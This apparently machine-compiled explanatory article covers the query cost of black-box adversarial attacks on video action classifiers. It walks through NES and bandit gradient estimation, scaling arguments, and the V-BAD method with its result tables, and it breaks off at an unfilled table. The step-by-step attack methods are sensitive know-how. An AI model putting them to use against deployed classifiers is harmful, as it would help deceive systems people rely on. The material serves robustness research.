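# The query cost of black-box adversarial attacks on video classifiers

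## Video classifiers, black-box access and the counting of queries

A video classifier is a neural network that takes a short clip and returns a label from a fixed list, usually the name of an action such as bowling or writing on a board. An adversarial attack changes the clip's pixels so that the classifier returns a wrong label, but so slightly that a viewer notices little or nothing. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the network's parameters and works only from inputs and outputs, repeatedly submitting a clip and adjusting it based on the answer. Each submission and its answer count as one query. An attack on a single clip can take from a handful to hundreds of thousands of queries, and that number largely determines whether anyone could carry it out against a real system.

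Research on adversarial attacks began with still images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data, a property now called transfer. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019) presented what was, to their knowledge, the first black-box attack on video classifiers.

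### Clips, classifiers and datasets

A clip is an array of numbers whose four axes are frame, height, width and colour channel. Each entry gives the intensity of red, green or blue at one pixel of one frame, and researchers usually rescale it to between 0 and 1. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels holds 150,528 such numbers, and a clip of 64 frames at that size holds about 9.6 million.

The classifier uses this array to compute a score for every label, and its last layer converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. It predicts the label with the highest probability. For a longer video, many systems classify several short clips and average the results. An attacker who submits the whole video still uses only one query, however many clips the system processes.

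The usual target classifiers differ mainly in how they handle time. C3D, from *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* (Tran, Bourdev and colleagues, 2014), slides small filters across space and time at once, over 16 frames of 112 × 112 pixels. The CNN+LSTM design, an early version of which appears in *Beyond Short Snippets* (2015), runs a convolutional neural network (CNN) on each frame and feeds the results in order to a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a recurrent network that carries a running state from frame to frame. TSN, from *Temporal Segment Networks* (2016), divides a video into segments, takes one short snippet from each and merges their class scores. The snippets contain only a small portion of the frames, so changing any other frame doesn't affect the output.

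I3D is the most frequent target in the early attack papers. Carreira and Zisserman (2017), in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, built it by "inflating" each square filter of a successful image network into a cube, repeating the image weights along the time axis. They trained it on 64-frame snippets. SlowFast, from *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (2018), runs two networks over the same clip, one at a low frame rate and a lighter one at a high frame rate. TPN, which Yang, Xu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Temporal Pyramid Network for Action Recognition*, adds a hierarchy of features to existing networks so that they can recognise an action at different speeds. Video transformers cut each frame into patches and process the clip as a sequence of patches. One of the first was TimeSformer, from *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (2021). Its standard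 version takes 8 frames of 224 × 224 pixels, according to the textbook chapter *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023), while another variant takes 96, so the number of values an attacker can change can differ twelvefold within one family of models.

Five public datasets supply most of the clips:

- UCF-101, which Soomro, Zamir and Shah (2012), in *UCF101*, assembled from user-uploaded video, has 101 action classes and more than 13,000 clips.
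- HMDB-51 has 6,849 clips in 51 classes, drawn from films and web video, by the count on Serre Lab's *HMDB51* page.
- Kinetics-400 is much larger. Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017), in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, collected at least 400 clips for each of 400 classes, every clip about ten seconds long and from a different YouTube video.
- Jester contains 148,092 three-second clips of people making hand gestures at a camera, in 27 classes. Many of the gestures, as Materzynska, Berger and colleagues, in *The Jester Dataset*, point out, look alike in any single frame: zooming in and zooming out, for instance.
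- Something-Something V2 has 220,847 clips and 174 labels, according to Qualcomm's *Something-Something v. 2 Dataset* page. The labels are templates such as "Picking [something] up", a scheme that Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and Michalski (2017), in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, devised so that the object would not give away the action.

The dataset affects how much a classifier depends on motion. Carreira and Zisserman compared I3D, using colour frames only, with a network that classified 25 separate frames and averaged the results. I3D was only slightly more accurate on UCF-101 (84.5% against 83.6%), but it led by more on Kinetics (71.1% against 62.2%). Still frames evidently contain most of the information a classifier needs for UCF-101, so success on that dataset does not necessarily mean that an attack can disrupt the recognition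 of movement.

### Adversarial examples and the sign step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described adversarial examples as inputs with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". Both halves of that phrase need a precise meaning. For "small", most work on video uses a perturbation bound, written ε: no value in the array may move by more than ε from its original. If x is the original clip and x_adv the altered one, the condition is

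$$\|x_{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where the left side stands for the largest change to any single value. Jiang and colleagues set ε to 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. The bound restricts the size of each change but not the number of changes, and an attack may shift every value in the clip.

An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier returns any label other than the correct one. A targeted attack succeeds only when the classifier returns the wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a bowling clip that the classifier labels "WritingOnBoard" after a targeted attack. Targeted attacks are strictly harder, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but not vice versa.

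To find the worst case, an attacker with full access to the network (a white-box attacker) can use projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard method. It rests on a loss, ℓ, a number that grows as the classifier's answer moves away from the correct label y. The gradient of the loss gives, for every value in the clip, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose. Each round of an untargeted attack computes

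$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\, \ell(f(x^t), y))\big).$$

Here f is the classifier, and the sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative, so every value in the clip moves up or down by the same small step α. The projection Π_ε brings any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. With ε = 0.05, α = 0.02 and a gradient that stays positive, a pixel value of 0.40 goes to 0.42, then 0.44, then 0.46, which the projection reduces to 0.45. For a targeted attack, the loss measures distance from the chosen label instead, and the step is taken in the direction that lowers the loss.

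A single step of this kind is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. Mądry and colleagues ran the repeated version from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which led them to conjecture that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against score-based attacks, still sets out both formulas.

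A black-box attacker cannot compute the gradient, but a rough substitute is enough for the sign step because only the direction of each change matters. The attacker can estimate the gradient from queries. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives the number of steps as L/N, where L is the number of queries allowed and N is the number used for each estimate. With 300,000 queries and 48 per estimate, that is 6,250 steps. Alternatively, the attacker can compute the perturbation on a substitute model they have full access to and rely on it transferring to the target. *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still divides black-box attacks on video into these two types, and many of the methods that need fewer queries combine them.

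### Three levels of access

Not every system returns the same amount of information with its answer. Suppose that a classifier has only three labels and that an attacker submits a clip of bowling, then submits it again with a slight change to the pixels. With made-up figures, the answers might be:

| Access | Original clip | Slightly changed clip |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | bowling 0.81, golf 0.14, writing on board 0.05 | bowling 0.79, golf 0.14, writing on board 0.07 |
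| Top class with its probability | bowling 0.81 | bowling 0.79 |
| Label only | bowling | bowling |

If the classifier returns all scores, the attacker learns that the change weakened "bowling" and strengthened "writing on board". If it returns only the top class and its probability, the attacker learns only that "bowling" weakened, which is enough for an untargeted attack but does not guide a targeted one. Ilyas and colleagues addressed this by starting with an example of the target class, so that the target label is already on top, and moving it step by step towards the original while keeping that label on top. Jiang and colleagues also assume access to the top class and its probability, and use the same method for video. If the classifier returns only the label, the answer is the same before and after the change, so the attacker cannot tell whether the change helped.

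All three levels had counterparts among image services in 2018. Ilyas and colleagues gave as examples a Clarifai detector of unsafe images that returned a probability, Google Cloud Vision, which returned confidence scores for some of the top classes, and Google Photos, which attached labels without scores. They also measured what each loss of information cost on a single image classifier, with targeted attacks at ε = 0.05:

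| Access | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top class with its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The first restriction multiplied the median number of queries by about four, and the second multiplied it by a further factor of more than fifty. These figures come from early algorithms tested on images, and the label-only row covers 100 images while the others cover 1,000. Even so, the increases are large enough to show that access to the scores saves an attacker many queries.

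Terms vary between papers. Attacks at the first two levels are score-based, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, contrasts them with "decision-based" attacks, which use only the final label. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Query Efficient Cross-Dataset Transferable Black-Box Attack on Action Recognition*, call decision-based attacks "hard-label" and consider them more realistic because deployed systems often withhold full scores. A few authors define "black-box" more narrowly. *VideoPure* (2025), a paper on defending video classifiers, reserves the term for attacks in which the attacker sees no output, and calls all attacks that use queries "soft black-box". A classifier that resists black-box attacks in this narrower sense has therefore been tested only against transferred perturbations.

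### Measuring the cost of an attack

These experiments set a query cap, Q, after which an attack on a clip counts as a failure. Jiang and colleagues set it at 300,000. The success rate, which some papers call the fooling rate, is the share of attacked clips for which the attack finds an adversarial example within both the cap and the perturbation bound. The clips are normally ones that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. Jiang and colleagues drew one such clip per class, so small differences between methods mean little, because a single clip moves the success rate by about one percentage point on UCF-101 and about two on HMDB-51.

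The number of queries varies greatly from clip to clip, so papers report an average or a median. Suppose an attack on five clips succeeds after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 44,000 queries and fails on the fifth at a cap of 300,000. The success rate is 80%. Over the four successes, the average is 12,500 queries and the median is 2,500, and the clip that took 44,000 queries accounts for nearly all of the difference. If the failure is counted as 300,000 queries, the average becomes 70,000. Jiang and colleagues leave failed attacks out, and two papers that treat failures differently can report very different query counts for the same attack. A higher cap can also raise both the success rate and the average, since the additional successes are clips that need more queries than the lower cap allowed.

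Each query takes an attacker money or time, and usually both. Ilyas and colleagues calculated that a million queries to the Clarifai detector would have cost $2,400 at 2018 prices, and they noted that slow responses and rate limits restrict an attacker even where the price does not. If a service took one second per answer, attacking a single clip with 300,000 sequential queries would take about three and a half days. Gupta and colleagues add that video makes the problem worse, because running a video classifier requires far more computation than running an image classifier. They object to calling an attack practical when it sets no upper limit on queries. Long runs of nearly identical submissions may also attract attention, and *TenAd* (2025), which proposes an attack that uses fewer queries, describes methods that need many as "inefficient and detectable".

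The number of queries also matters to defenders. The operator of a service can charge for queries, limit them per account or watch for suspicious series of them, and these measures must be stricter if an attack needs fewer queries. Developers who attack their own models to test them also use computing time on every query. NIST calls reducing the number of queries the primary challenge in black-box attacks and reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000, though that estimate is for machine-learning classifiers in general. For video, *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* still described high query numbers as an unsolved difficulty in 2025 and attributed them to the size of the input.

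## Why gradient estimation costs more on video than on images

Zeroth-order methods estimate the gradient for the sign step from loss values alone. The gradient has one entry for each value in the clip, often dozens of times as many as for an image. The first researchers to attack video classifiers this way found that the number of queries grew far less than the number of entries, although they had expected it to grow in proportion.

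### Finite differences

The most direct estimator is the finite difference. The attacker submits the clip x, raises one value by a small amount σ and submits the clip again. If ℓ(x) is the loss at x, and e_i is an array with 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else, then the i-th entry of the gradient g is approximately

$$g_i \approx \frac{\ell(x+\sigma e_i)-\ell(x)}{\sigma}.$$

Each step of the attack takes d + 1 queries for a clip of d values, one for the original clip and one for each value.

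| Input | Values (d) | Time for one estimate at one query per second |
|---|---|---|
| Colour image, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1.7 days |
| 16 frames of 112 × 112 | 602,112 | 7 days |
| 32 frames of 224 × 224 | 4,816,896 | 56 days |

Jiang and colleagues set a cap of 300,000 queries, which would be enough for one full gradient estimate on the image, just under half of one on the smaller clip and about 6% of one on the larger.

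The sign step can succeed with a rough gradient estimate. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) gave the correct sign to a random 20% of the gradient's entries and random signs to the rest. A single sign step with ε = 0.05 still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

A smaller σ gives a more accurate slope in principle, but rounding errors and noise may then hide the difference between the two losses. Jiang and colleagues used noise of about 0.001 per value for untargeted attacks and 0.000001 for targeted ones, where a larger change might stop the target label from ranking first. An ordinary 8-bit video file stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, so the targeted setting works only if the classifier accepts unrounded numbers.

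### Random directions

An attacker can change every pixel value at once by adding a faint pattern of random noise, u, instead of testing one value at a time. The change in loss gives the slope along u, which equals ⟨g, u⟩, the sum over all positions of the entry in the gradient g times the entry in u. The attacker learns almost nothing about any particular pixel from one slope. But if the attacker multiplies each pattern by its slope and averages over many patterns, the result tends towards the gradient.

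Natural evolution strategies (NES), the estimator behind the 11,550-query median of Ilyas and colleagues, uses each pattern twice, once added and once subtracted:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2q\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\big[\ell(x+\sigma u_i)-\ell(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i.$$

If the loss is 1.30 after adding a pattern to x and 1.26 after subtracting it, the pattern points partly in a direction that increases the loss, so it enters the sum with a positive weight. Subtracting one loss from the other removes whatever they have in common, including the loss at x, which would otherwise add a lot of noise. Each estimate takes 2q queries for q patterns.

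NES throws its estimate away after every step. *Prior Convictions* introduced a method that keeps it, borrowed from bandit problems, in which a player learns only the payoff of the action just taken. The attacker holds a running estimate v, which starts at zero. At each step the attacker draws one noise pattern u, moves the clip a small distance τ along v + δu and then along v − δu, submits both versions and updates

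$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\,\frac{\ell(x+\tau(v+\delta u))-\ell(x+\tau(v-\delta u))}{\delta\tau}\,u,$$

where δ sets how far the two trial directions differ and η how fast v changes. The clip then takes its own step along v, and v carries over to the next round. Each round costs two queries, against 48 or more for a typical NES estimate.

Carrying v over makes sense only if the gradient changes slowly. *Prior Convictions* reports that it does: along the path of an NES attack on ImageNet images, successive gradients had a cosine of about 0.9. (The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.) The same paper found that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries, so a second version of the method gives every pixel in a square tile the same noise. With a cap of 10,000 queries and a limit on the change to each value, untargeted attacks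 on one image classifier gave these results:

| Method | Failure rate | Average queries, all successes | Average queries, images NES also fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandit | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandit with tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

In the third column, the plain bandit method appears to need at least as many queries as NES because it also succeeded on harder images, which raised its average. On the images where both methods succeeded, it used 30% fewer queries. *Motion-Excited Sampler* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to video with the same two-query update, but replaces the plain noise with noise that follows the motion in the clip.

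### How alignment depends on the number of values

The cosine between an estimate and the true gradient also measures how good the estimate is, and its typical size follows from a short argument. Take d random directions, all perpendicular to one another, which is enough to span the whole space. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared cosines between the gradient and these directions add up to exactly 1. No direction is special, so each squared cosine has an expected value of 1/d. An attacker who measures the slope along only q of the directions can reconstruct the part of the gradient that lies within them, and for that part

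$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2] = \frac{q}{d}.$$

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that no other combination of the sampled directions aligns better with the gradient. Independent noise patterns, such as those in NES, overlap slightly. For these, a theorem in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) gives q/(d + q − 1) on a closely related measure, which is nearly equal to q/d when d is in the hundreds of thousands. When the attacker learns only whether each slope is positive or negative, Ma and colleagues derived an expected squared cosine of (2(q − 1)/π + 1)/d, or about 64% of q/d when q is large.

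With 48 directions, the typical cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients is 0.018 for a 224 × 224 image and 0.0032 for a clip of 32 frames of that size. The clip's figure is close to the 0.0030 that Jiang and colleagues measured for their pixel-by-pixel NES attack. Matching the image's 0.018 on the clip would take 32 times as many directions, or 1,536 per step.

The measured gap between video and images is much smaller than reasoning of this kind led Jiang and colleagues to claim. They wrote that attacks on video "generally require two orders of magnitude more queries" than attacks on images. The NES attack they ran as a baseline needed an average of 62,744 to 104,986 queries for a targeted success on I3D, depending on the dataset. Ilyas and colleagues had needed a median of 49,624 for the same attack on images, with the same access and the same ε. The attack therefore took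 only 1.3 to 2.1 times as many queries on video, although the clips, at 224 × 224 pixels, held 18 to 36 times as many values as the images. This ratio is loose because the networks differ and it compares averages with a median. Averages in this field usually exceed medians, so a like-for-like comparison would probably bring the two query counts even closer.

### Why the number of values can cancel out

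A sign step that changes all d values by ε has length ε√d, so it is longer for larger clips. With ε = 0.05, the length is 19 for the image and 110 for the 32-frame clip. Although the estimated direction is less accurate on video, the attacker moves further along it in each step.

To first order, meaning that the loss is treated as a straight slope over the whole step, the change in loss is the length of the gradient, ‖g‖, times the length of the step, times the cosine between them. The typical cosine of the estimate is √(q/d). Keeping only the signs of its entries lowers this by a further factor of √(2/π), or about 0.8, if the entries are distributed like Gaussian noise. Multiplying everything together gives

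$$\Delta\ell \approx \|g\|\cdot\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{q}{d}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = \varepsilon\,\|g\|\sqrt{\frac{2q}{\pi}},$$

and d has cancelled. If the label changes once the loss has risen by Δℓ, the attacker needs

$$q \approx \frac{\pi}{2}\left(\frac{\Delta\ell}{\varepsilon\|g\|}\right)^2$$

directions. With made-up figures, a required rise of 2, ε = 0.05 and a gradient of length 4 give 157 directions, or 314 queries in pairs. Halving either ε or ‖g‖ raises this to 628 directions. Two attacks that differ only by a factor of two in their perturbation bound should therefore differ by about four in cost, however large the clip.

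Spreading the queries over many small steps doesn't change the order of magnitude of the total number needed, as long as the gradient stays roughly constant. The errors of successive steps partly cancel, so after n steps of size α a typical pixel value has moved only about α√n from where it began, and the attacker can take correspondingly more steps before reaching the perturbation bound.

A larger clip makes a white-box attack stronger, but a black-box attacker with a fixed number of queries doesn't gain that extra strength. If the gradient's entries are spread like Gaussian noise, a white-box sign step changes the loss by about ε‖g‖√(2d/π), and a step estimated from q random directions achieves only a fraction √(q/d) of that change. Reaching half the white-box effect would take d/4 directions, which is more than 1.2 million for the 32-frame clip. An attacker who only wants a wrong label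 usually needs far fewer.

### The effect of adding frames

Since d cancels, the effect of extra frames depends on what they do to ‖g‖. Take a model that scores each of T frames separately and averages the scores, and suppose that a single frame on its own would have a gradient of length r. Averaging divides each frame's gradient by T. The squared lengths then add up over the frames:

$$\|g\|^2 = T\cdot\left(\frac{r}{T}\right)^2 = \frac{r^2}{T}, \qquad \|g\| = \frac{r}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

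The number of directions grows as 1/‖g‖², and so in proportion to the number of frames, T. For this model, 32 frames require 32 times as many queries as one, as in the pessimistic forecast.

In TSN, frames outside the sampled snippets have zero gradient. They increase d and lower the cosine, but they don't change ‖g‖, so to first order they don't increase the number of queries. In a network that responds to movement, a small change spread over several frames might have more effect than the same change in one frame. The gradient would then shrink more slowly than 1/√T, or not at all.

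Jiang and colleagues' NES baseline used 64-frame clips for Kinetics-400 and 32-frame clips for UCF-101, so the Kinetics attacks had twice as many values to estimate. Against I3D, they still took fewer queries: 84,380 against 104,986 for targeted attacks, and 3,167 against 11,571 for untargeted ones. I3D was also much less accurate on Kinetics (64.7% against 91.3%), and its correct predictions there may have had smaller margins, which would reduce the Δℓ an untargeted attack needs. The two datasets differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of clip length, but other factors evidently outweighed it.

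### Where the first-order argument fails

The argument assumes that the slope stays the same over the whole step, but a real loss surface curves. Nearly all of an estimated sign step is random noise, and on the 32-frame clip that noise has a length of about 110. To second order, random signs change the loss on average by ε²/2 times the sum of the curvatures along all d axes. This change does not depend on the estimate, need not shrink as d grows, and can help or hinder the attacker. Smaller steps with fresh estimates reduce the problem but require more queries.

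Clipping also makes the real step shorter than ε√d, because pixels cannot go darker than black or brighter than white, and the projection stops any value that has already reached the bound. The step shrinks most in dark or overexposed footage and late in an attack.

The most serious failure occurs when scores saturate. If a classifier gives "bowling" a probability of 0.99999, small changes to the clip barely affect that number, so ‖g‖ is close to zero and the formula gives an enormous q. Rounding in the returned score may then hide the slope completely. Zhang and colleagues partly avoid this by using the gap between the two highest logits (the scores before conversion to probabilities), which don't flatten out in the same way. An attacker who receives all the probabilities can recover this gap by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the two highest, unless the service rounds them too coarsely.

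An attacker can check ‖g‖ directly. Cheng and colleagues measure the slope along S random directions of length 1 and use

$$\|g\| \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\langle g, w_s\rangle^2},$$

where the w_s are the directions. Fifty directions give the length to within about 10%, so measuring how ‖g‖ varies with clip length or architecture would be cheap.

### What optimisation theory proves

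Dimension matters more in formal results. In *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (2011; journal version with Vladimir Spokoiny, 2017), Nesterov proved that random-direction methods in d dimensions usually need at most d times as many iterations as ordinary gradient methods. An estimate from one random direction is right on average, but its expected squared length can be as much as d + 4 times that of the gradient, so the method must take steps about d times shorter to stay stable. The main results cover convex functions, which have no misleading local minima. Nesterov obtained the same factor of d for the number of iterations needed to reach a nearly flat point on smooth non-convex functions, such as those that arise with neural networks. In a numerical test on a simple convex function, the random method needed about 4d times as many iterations as the gradient method,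 and he traced the extra factor of four to a cautious choice of step size.

Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, showed that this dependence is unavoidable in general. With two loss values per iteration, the error after a given number of iterations is up to √d times larger than with full gradients. Because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of iterations, matching the full-gradient error can take up to d times as many iterations. With m loss values per iteration, the factor in the error falls to √(d/m). It approaches 1 as m approaches d, when finite differences would also recover the whole gradient. They also proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor.

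These theorems are compatible with the cancellation of d. They concern how long it takes to get close to the best point in a region whose size stays fixed as d grows. In an attack, the region allowed by the perturbation bound grows with d, since its corners lie ε√d from the original clip, and the attacker can stop at the first wrong label instead of approaching the best point.

The lower bound also has to hold for every possible gradient. Duchi and colleagues proved it with linear functions whose slopes could point anywhere, and *Prior Convictions* makes a similar assumption when it shows that NES is close to optimal. Real gradients have more structure. Suppose the attacker draws noise only from a family of patterns with m free parameters, such as square tiles, and these patterns can reproduce a share s of the gradient's squared length. The expected squared cosine becomes sq/m instead of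 q/d, and the number of directions needed falls by a factor of sd/m. Tiles of 8 × 8 pixels make m 64 times smaller than d, so if they captured a quarter of the squared length, the attack would need 16 times fewer directions. Repeating one pattern across all frames could similarly eliminate the extra queries caused by averaging, provided that the frames have similar gradients. *Prior Convictions* also considered methods that exploit sparse signals, in which most entries are zero, but rejected them because loss gradients don't appear to be sparse.

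A substitute model can also supply a direction. Cheng and colleagues found that an attacker does best to use the substitute's gradient alone, without the q random directions, when its squared cosine with the target's gradient reaches (2q − 1)/(d + 2q − 2). For q = 50, the cosine has to reach 0.026 on a 224 × 224 image but only 0.0045 on 32 frames of that size, so on video even a poorly aligned gradient can be more useful than 50 random directions.

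## Correcting image-model gradients patch by patch

V-BAD, the framework that Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts its gradient estimate from a pattern of pixel changes produced by ordinary image classifiers rather than from random noise. The attacker can run these classifiers without using any queries. V-BAD then divides the pattern into patches and uses queries to estimate a correction for every patch at once. It used 35 to 47% fewer queries than pixel-by-pixel estimation for targeted attacks and 68 to 94% fewer for untargeted ones. The image classifiers account for only part of that reduction, and how large a part depends on the target. Zhang and colleagues, who adopted its experimental setting a year later, credit V-BAD as the first black-box attack on video.

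### One iteration

The attacker first needs image classifiers with public parameters. Jiang and colleagues used three, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-169, all trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. The labels of these networks are not the action labels of the video classifier, so the attack ignores them and works on features, the numbers in one of a network's inner layers. It looks for pixel changes that bring the features of each frame closer to a chosen set of target features. In an untargeted attack, the target features are those of random noise. In a targeted attack, they are those of the matching frame in a clip of the target class. The resulting pattern is

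$$h = -\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_x\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\|b_n\circ F(x_n)-b_n\circ r_n\big\|^2\Big),$$

where N is the number of frames, F(x_n) stands for the features of frame n and r_n for its target features. The mask b_n sets a random selection of features to zero, so that the attack doesn't get stuck with one bad pattern. The sign function reduces the result to "up" or "down" for every value in the clip. With three networks, the attacker averages their patterns. Each frame passes through the networks alone, so h contains no information about movement.

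The attacker then divides every frame into an 8 × 8 grid, which gives 64 patches per frame and 2,048 for a 32-frame clip. If the frames measure 224 × 224 pixels, each patch covers 28 × 28 pixels, or 2,352 values across three color channels. The patch direction u_m is the part of h inside patch m, scaled to length 1, with zeros everywhere else.

The attacker now starts querying the target, using NES to jointly estimate the weights v_1 to v_2048, one for each patch direction. The attacker draws 24 noise patterns, each now made of only 2,048 random numbers that multiply the patch directions, and makes the usual pair of queries for each, 48 in total. Before averaging, the attack replaces the losses with values based on their rank, so one extreme loss can't dominate the estimate.

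Finally, the attacker takes a sign step along the weighted pattern:

$$x^{t} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{t-1}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_m \hat v_m u_m\Big)\Big).$$

Within a patch, the weight multiplies every value by the same number, and the sign function then discards the size of that number. The correction therefore comes down to one choice per patch: keep the image models' pattern or reverse it. (The printed pseudocode for the targeted attack omits the sign function, in which case patches with larger weights would also move further.)

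### Why the weights give a projection

If a weight v_m increases slightly, the clip moves a little way along u_m, and by the chain rule the loss changes at a rate of ⟨u_m, g⟩, where g is the true gradient. With every slope measured perfectly, the corrected pattern would be

$$\hat g = \sum_m \langle u_m, g\rangle\,u_m.$$

The patches don't overlap, so the patch directions are perpendicular, and this sum is the projection of g onto the space they span. It is the closest pattern to the true gradient that the attacker could build from these patches.

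The projection can correct a patch in which all the pattern's signs are wrong, but not one in which only some are. Suppose a clip has four values, with two in each patch. The true gradient is (3, 1, −2, 4), and the image models give the pattern (+1, +1, +1, −1). The pattern's signs are right in the first patch and reversed in the second, and its cosine with the gradient is −0.18. The slopes along the two patch directions are 2.83 and −4.24, so the projection is (2, 2, −3, 3). All four signs are now correct, and the cosine is 0.93. If the gradient's second entry were −1 instead of 1, one of the pattern's two signs in the first patch would be wrong, and no single weight for that patch could make both correct.

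Smaller patches would leave fewer such errors. If every value were its own patch, the projection would be the gradient itself, but the attacker would again have to estimate millions of numbers. Even the 2,048 weights are far too many for 24 noise patterns to measure well. By the q/d rule for random directions, the estimate has a typical cosine of √(24/2048), or 0.11, with the projection. If the slopes follow a Gaussian distribution, about 53% of the patches get the correct sign at each step. The attack works because it takes many such steps.

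### Starting from a clip of the target class

The classifier returns only its top label and that label's probability, so a targeted V-BAD attack starts from a real example of the target class, as the attack by Ilyas and colleagues does. To get a bowling clip labelled "writing on board", the attacker takes a clip of someone writing on a board and gradually changes it to resemble the bowling clip.

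The attacker does this by shrinking the perturbation bound ε from 1, which allows any clip, to 0.05. Suppose a pixel value is 0.30 in the bowling clip and 0.90 in the starting clip. The value can be at most 0.80 when ε reaches 0.5, and at most 0.35 when ε reaches 0.05. The same bound applies to every other pixel value, and the sign steps have to keep "writing on board" as the top prediction while ε shrinks.

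Each round computes a corrected pattern and tries a step within a slightly smaller bound. If the target label stays on top, the attacker keeps the new clip and the new bound. Otherwise, the attacker retries the step within the old bound and discards it if the target label still doesn't stay on top. The attacker halves the step size when more than half of the attempts lose the label, and halves the amount by which the bound shrinks after 100 failures to shrink it. The ranking of losses also assigns the worst value to any noise pattern that displaces the target label. The attack succeeds only if the bound reaches 0.05. If the queries run out first, the attacker still has a clip with the target label, but the changes to it are too large.

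### Query counts against two baselines

Jiang and colleagues attacked one correctly classified clip per class, with ε = 0.05, a cap of 300,000 queries and a random target class for each targeted attack. They built both baselines inside their own framework. The pixel-wise baseline is the NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues, with 96 queries per estimate instead of 48 because it must estimate many more numbers. The random-group baseline uses no image models. It adapts an image attack that sorts pixels into arbitrary groups, and all values in a group move up or down together.

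Average queries for a successful targeted attack, with the success rate in brackets, were as follows:

| Classifier and dataset | V-BAD | Random groups | Pixel-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, UCF-101 | 60,687 (98.0%) | 67,909 (96.0%) | 104,986 (96.0%) |
| I3D, HMDB-51 | 34,260 (96.8%) | 40,824 (96.1%) | 62,744 (96.8%) |
| I3D, Kinetics-400 | 54,528 (100%) | 63,761 (98.0%) | 84,380 (97.0%) |
| CNN+LSTM, UCF-101 | 84,294 (93.1%) | 147,322 (45.5%) | 159,723 (60.4%) |
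| CNN+LSTM, HMDB-51 | 44,944 (98.0%) | 67,037 (82.4%) | 72,697 (90.2%) |
| CNN+LSTM, Kinetics-400 | 70,897 (97.0%) | 109,314 (73.0%) | 117,368 (85.0%) |

The averages leave out failed attacks, which makes the baselines look more efficient on CNN+LSTM than they are. On UCF-101, counting each failure as 300,000 queries would raise V-BAD's average to about 99,000 and the pixel-wise average to about 215,000.

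Untargeted attacks succeeded on at least 98% of clips with every method, so their averages are easier to compare:

| Classifier and dataset | V-BAD | Random groups | Pixel-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, UCF-101 | 3,642 | 5,143 | 11,571 |
| I3D, HMDB-51 | 1,152 | 1,863 | 4,162 |
| I3D, Kinetics-400 | 1,012 | 1,496 | 3,167 |
| CNN+LSTM, UCF-101 | 784 | 8,674 | 12,628 |
| CNN+LSTM, HMDB-51 | 197 | 684 | 1,013 |
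| CNN+LSTM, Kinetics-400 | 293 | 1,181 | 1,480 |

At 48 queries per estimate, 197 queries amount to about four steps.

The query counts vary with the target network. *Black-box adversarial attacks on videos* (2020), a US patent on V-BAD, reports 66,379 queries for V-BAD and 98,402 for the pixel-wise baseline in targeted attacks on I3D with Kinetics-400. Both counts are about a fifth higher than in the paper, and the patent's I3D network was slightly less accurate on that dataset (62.3% against 64.7%). In both documents, V-BAD needs about a third fewer queries than the baseline.

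Besides queries, the attack requires computation on the attacker's own hardware. A targeted attack of 60,687 queries takes roughly 1,200 steps, and each step runs three image networks forwards and backwards over 32 frames, for a total of more than 100,000 gradient computations for one clip.

### Replacing one component at a time

Jiang and colleagues tested which parts of V-BAD mattered by changing one component at a time and attacking clips from 20 UCF-101 classes. The query counts are in the range of those for their targeted attacks. The last column is a recalculation that counts each failure as 300,000 queries.

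| Version | Average queries, successes only | Success rate | Average with failures at the cap |
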